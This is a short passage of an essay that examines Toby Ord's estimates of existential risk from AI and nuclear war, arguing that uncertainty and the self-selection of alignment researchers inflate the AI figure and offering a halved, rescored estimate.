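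Part of the gap between the estimates for AI and nuclear war reflects how little anyone knows about AI. Koehler noticed that Ord tends to give higher estimates to less precedented risks. Ord agreed, telling Wiblin and colleagues that a long record provides data to confirm that a risk is low, while an uncertain risk could still be high. Ord applies this rule consistently, since he also keeps 2% for nuclear war mainly to cover effects that nobody has modelled. But new evidence about AI could quickly change the part of the gap that comes from uncertainty.

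Ord treats experts' opinions less evenly. He was reassured that even nuclear winter researchers, whose field may attract people with extreme views, do not expect extinction. Alignment research may attract such people too, but he cites its researchers' pessimism in support of his 20%. If so, their worry is weaker evidence than it first appears, though it is still some evidence, since they have studied the problem closely. Halving the 20% for this reason would reduce the rescored loss from AI to 3.8%, a little over six times the 0.59% for nuclear war.
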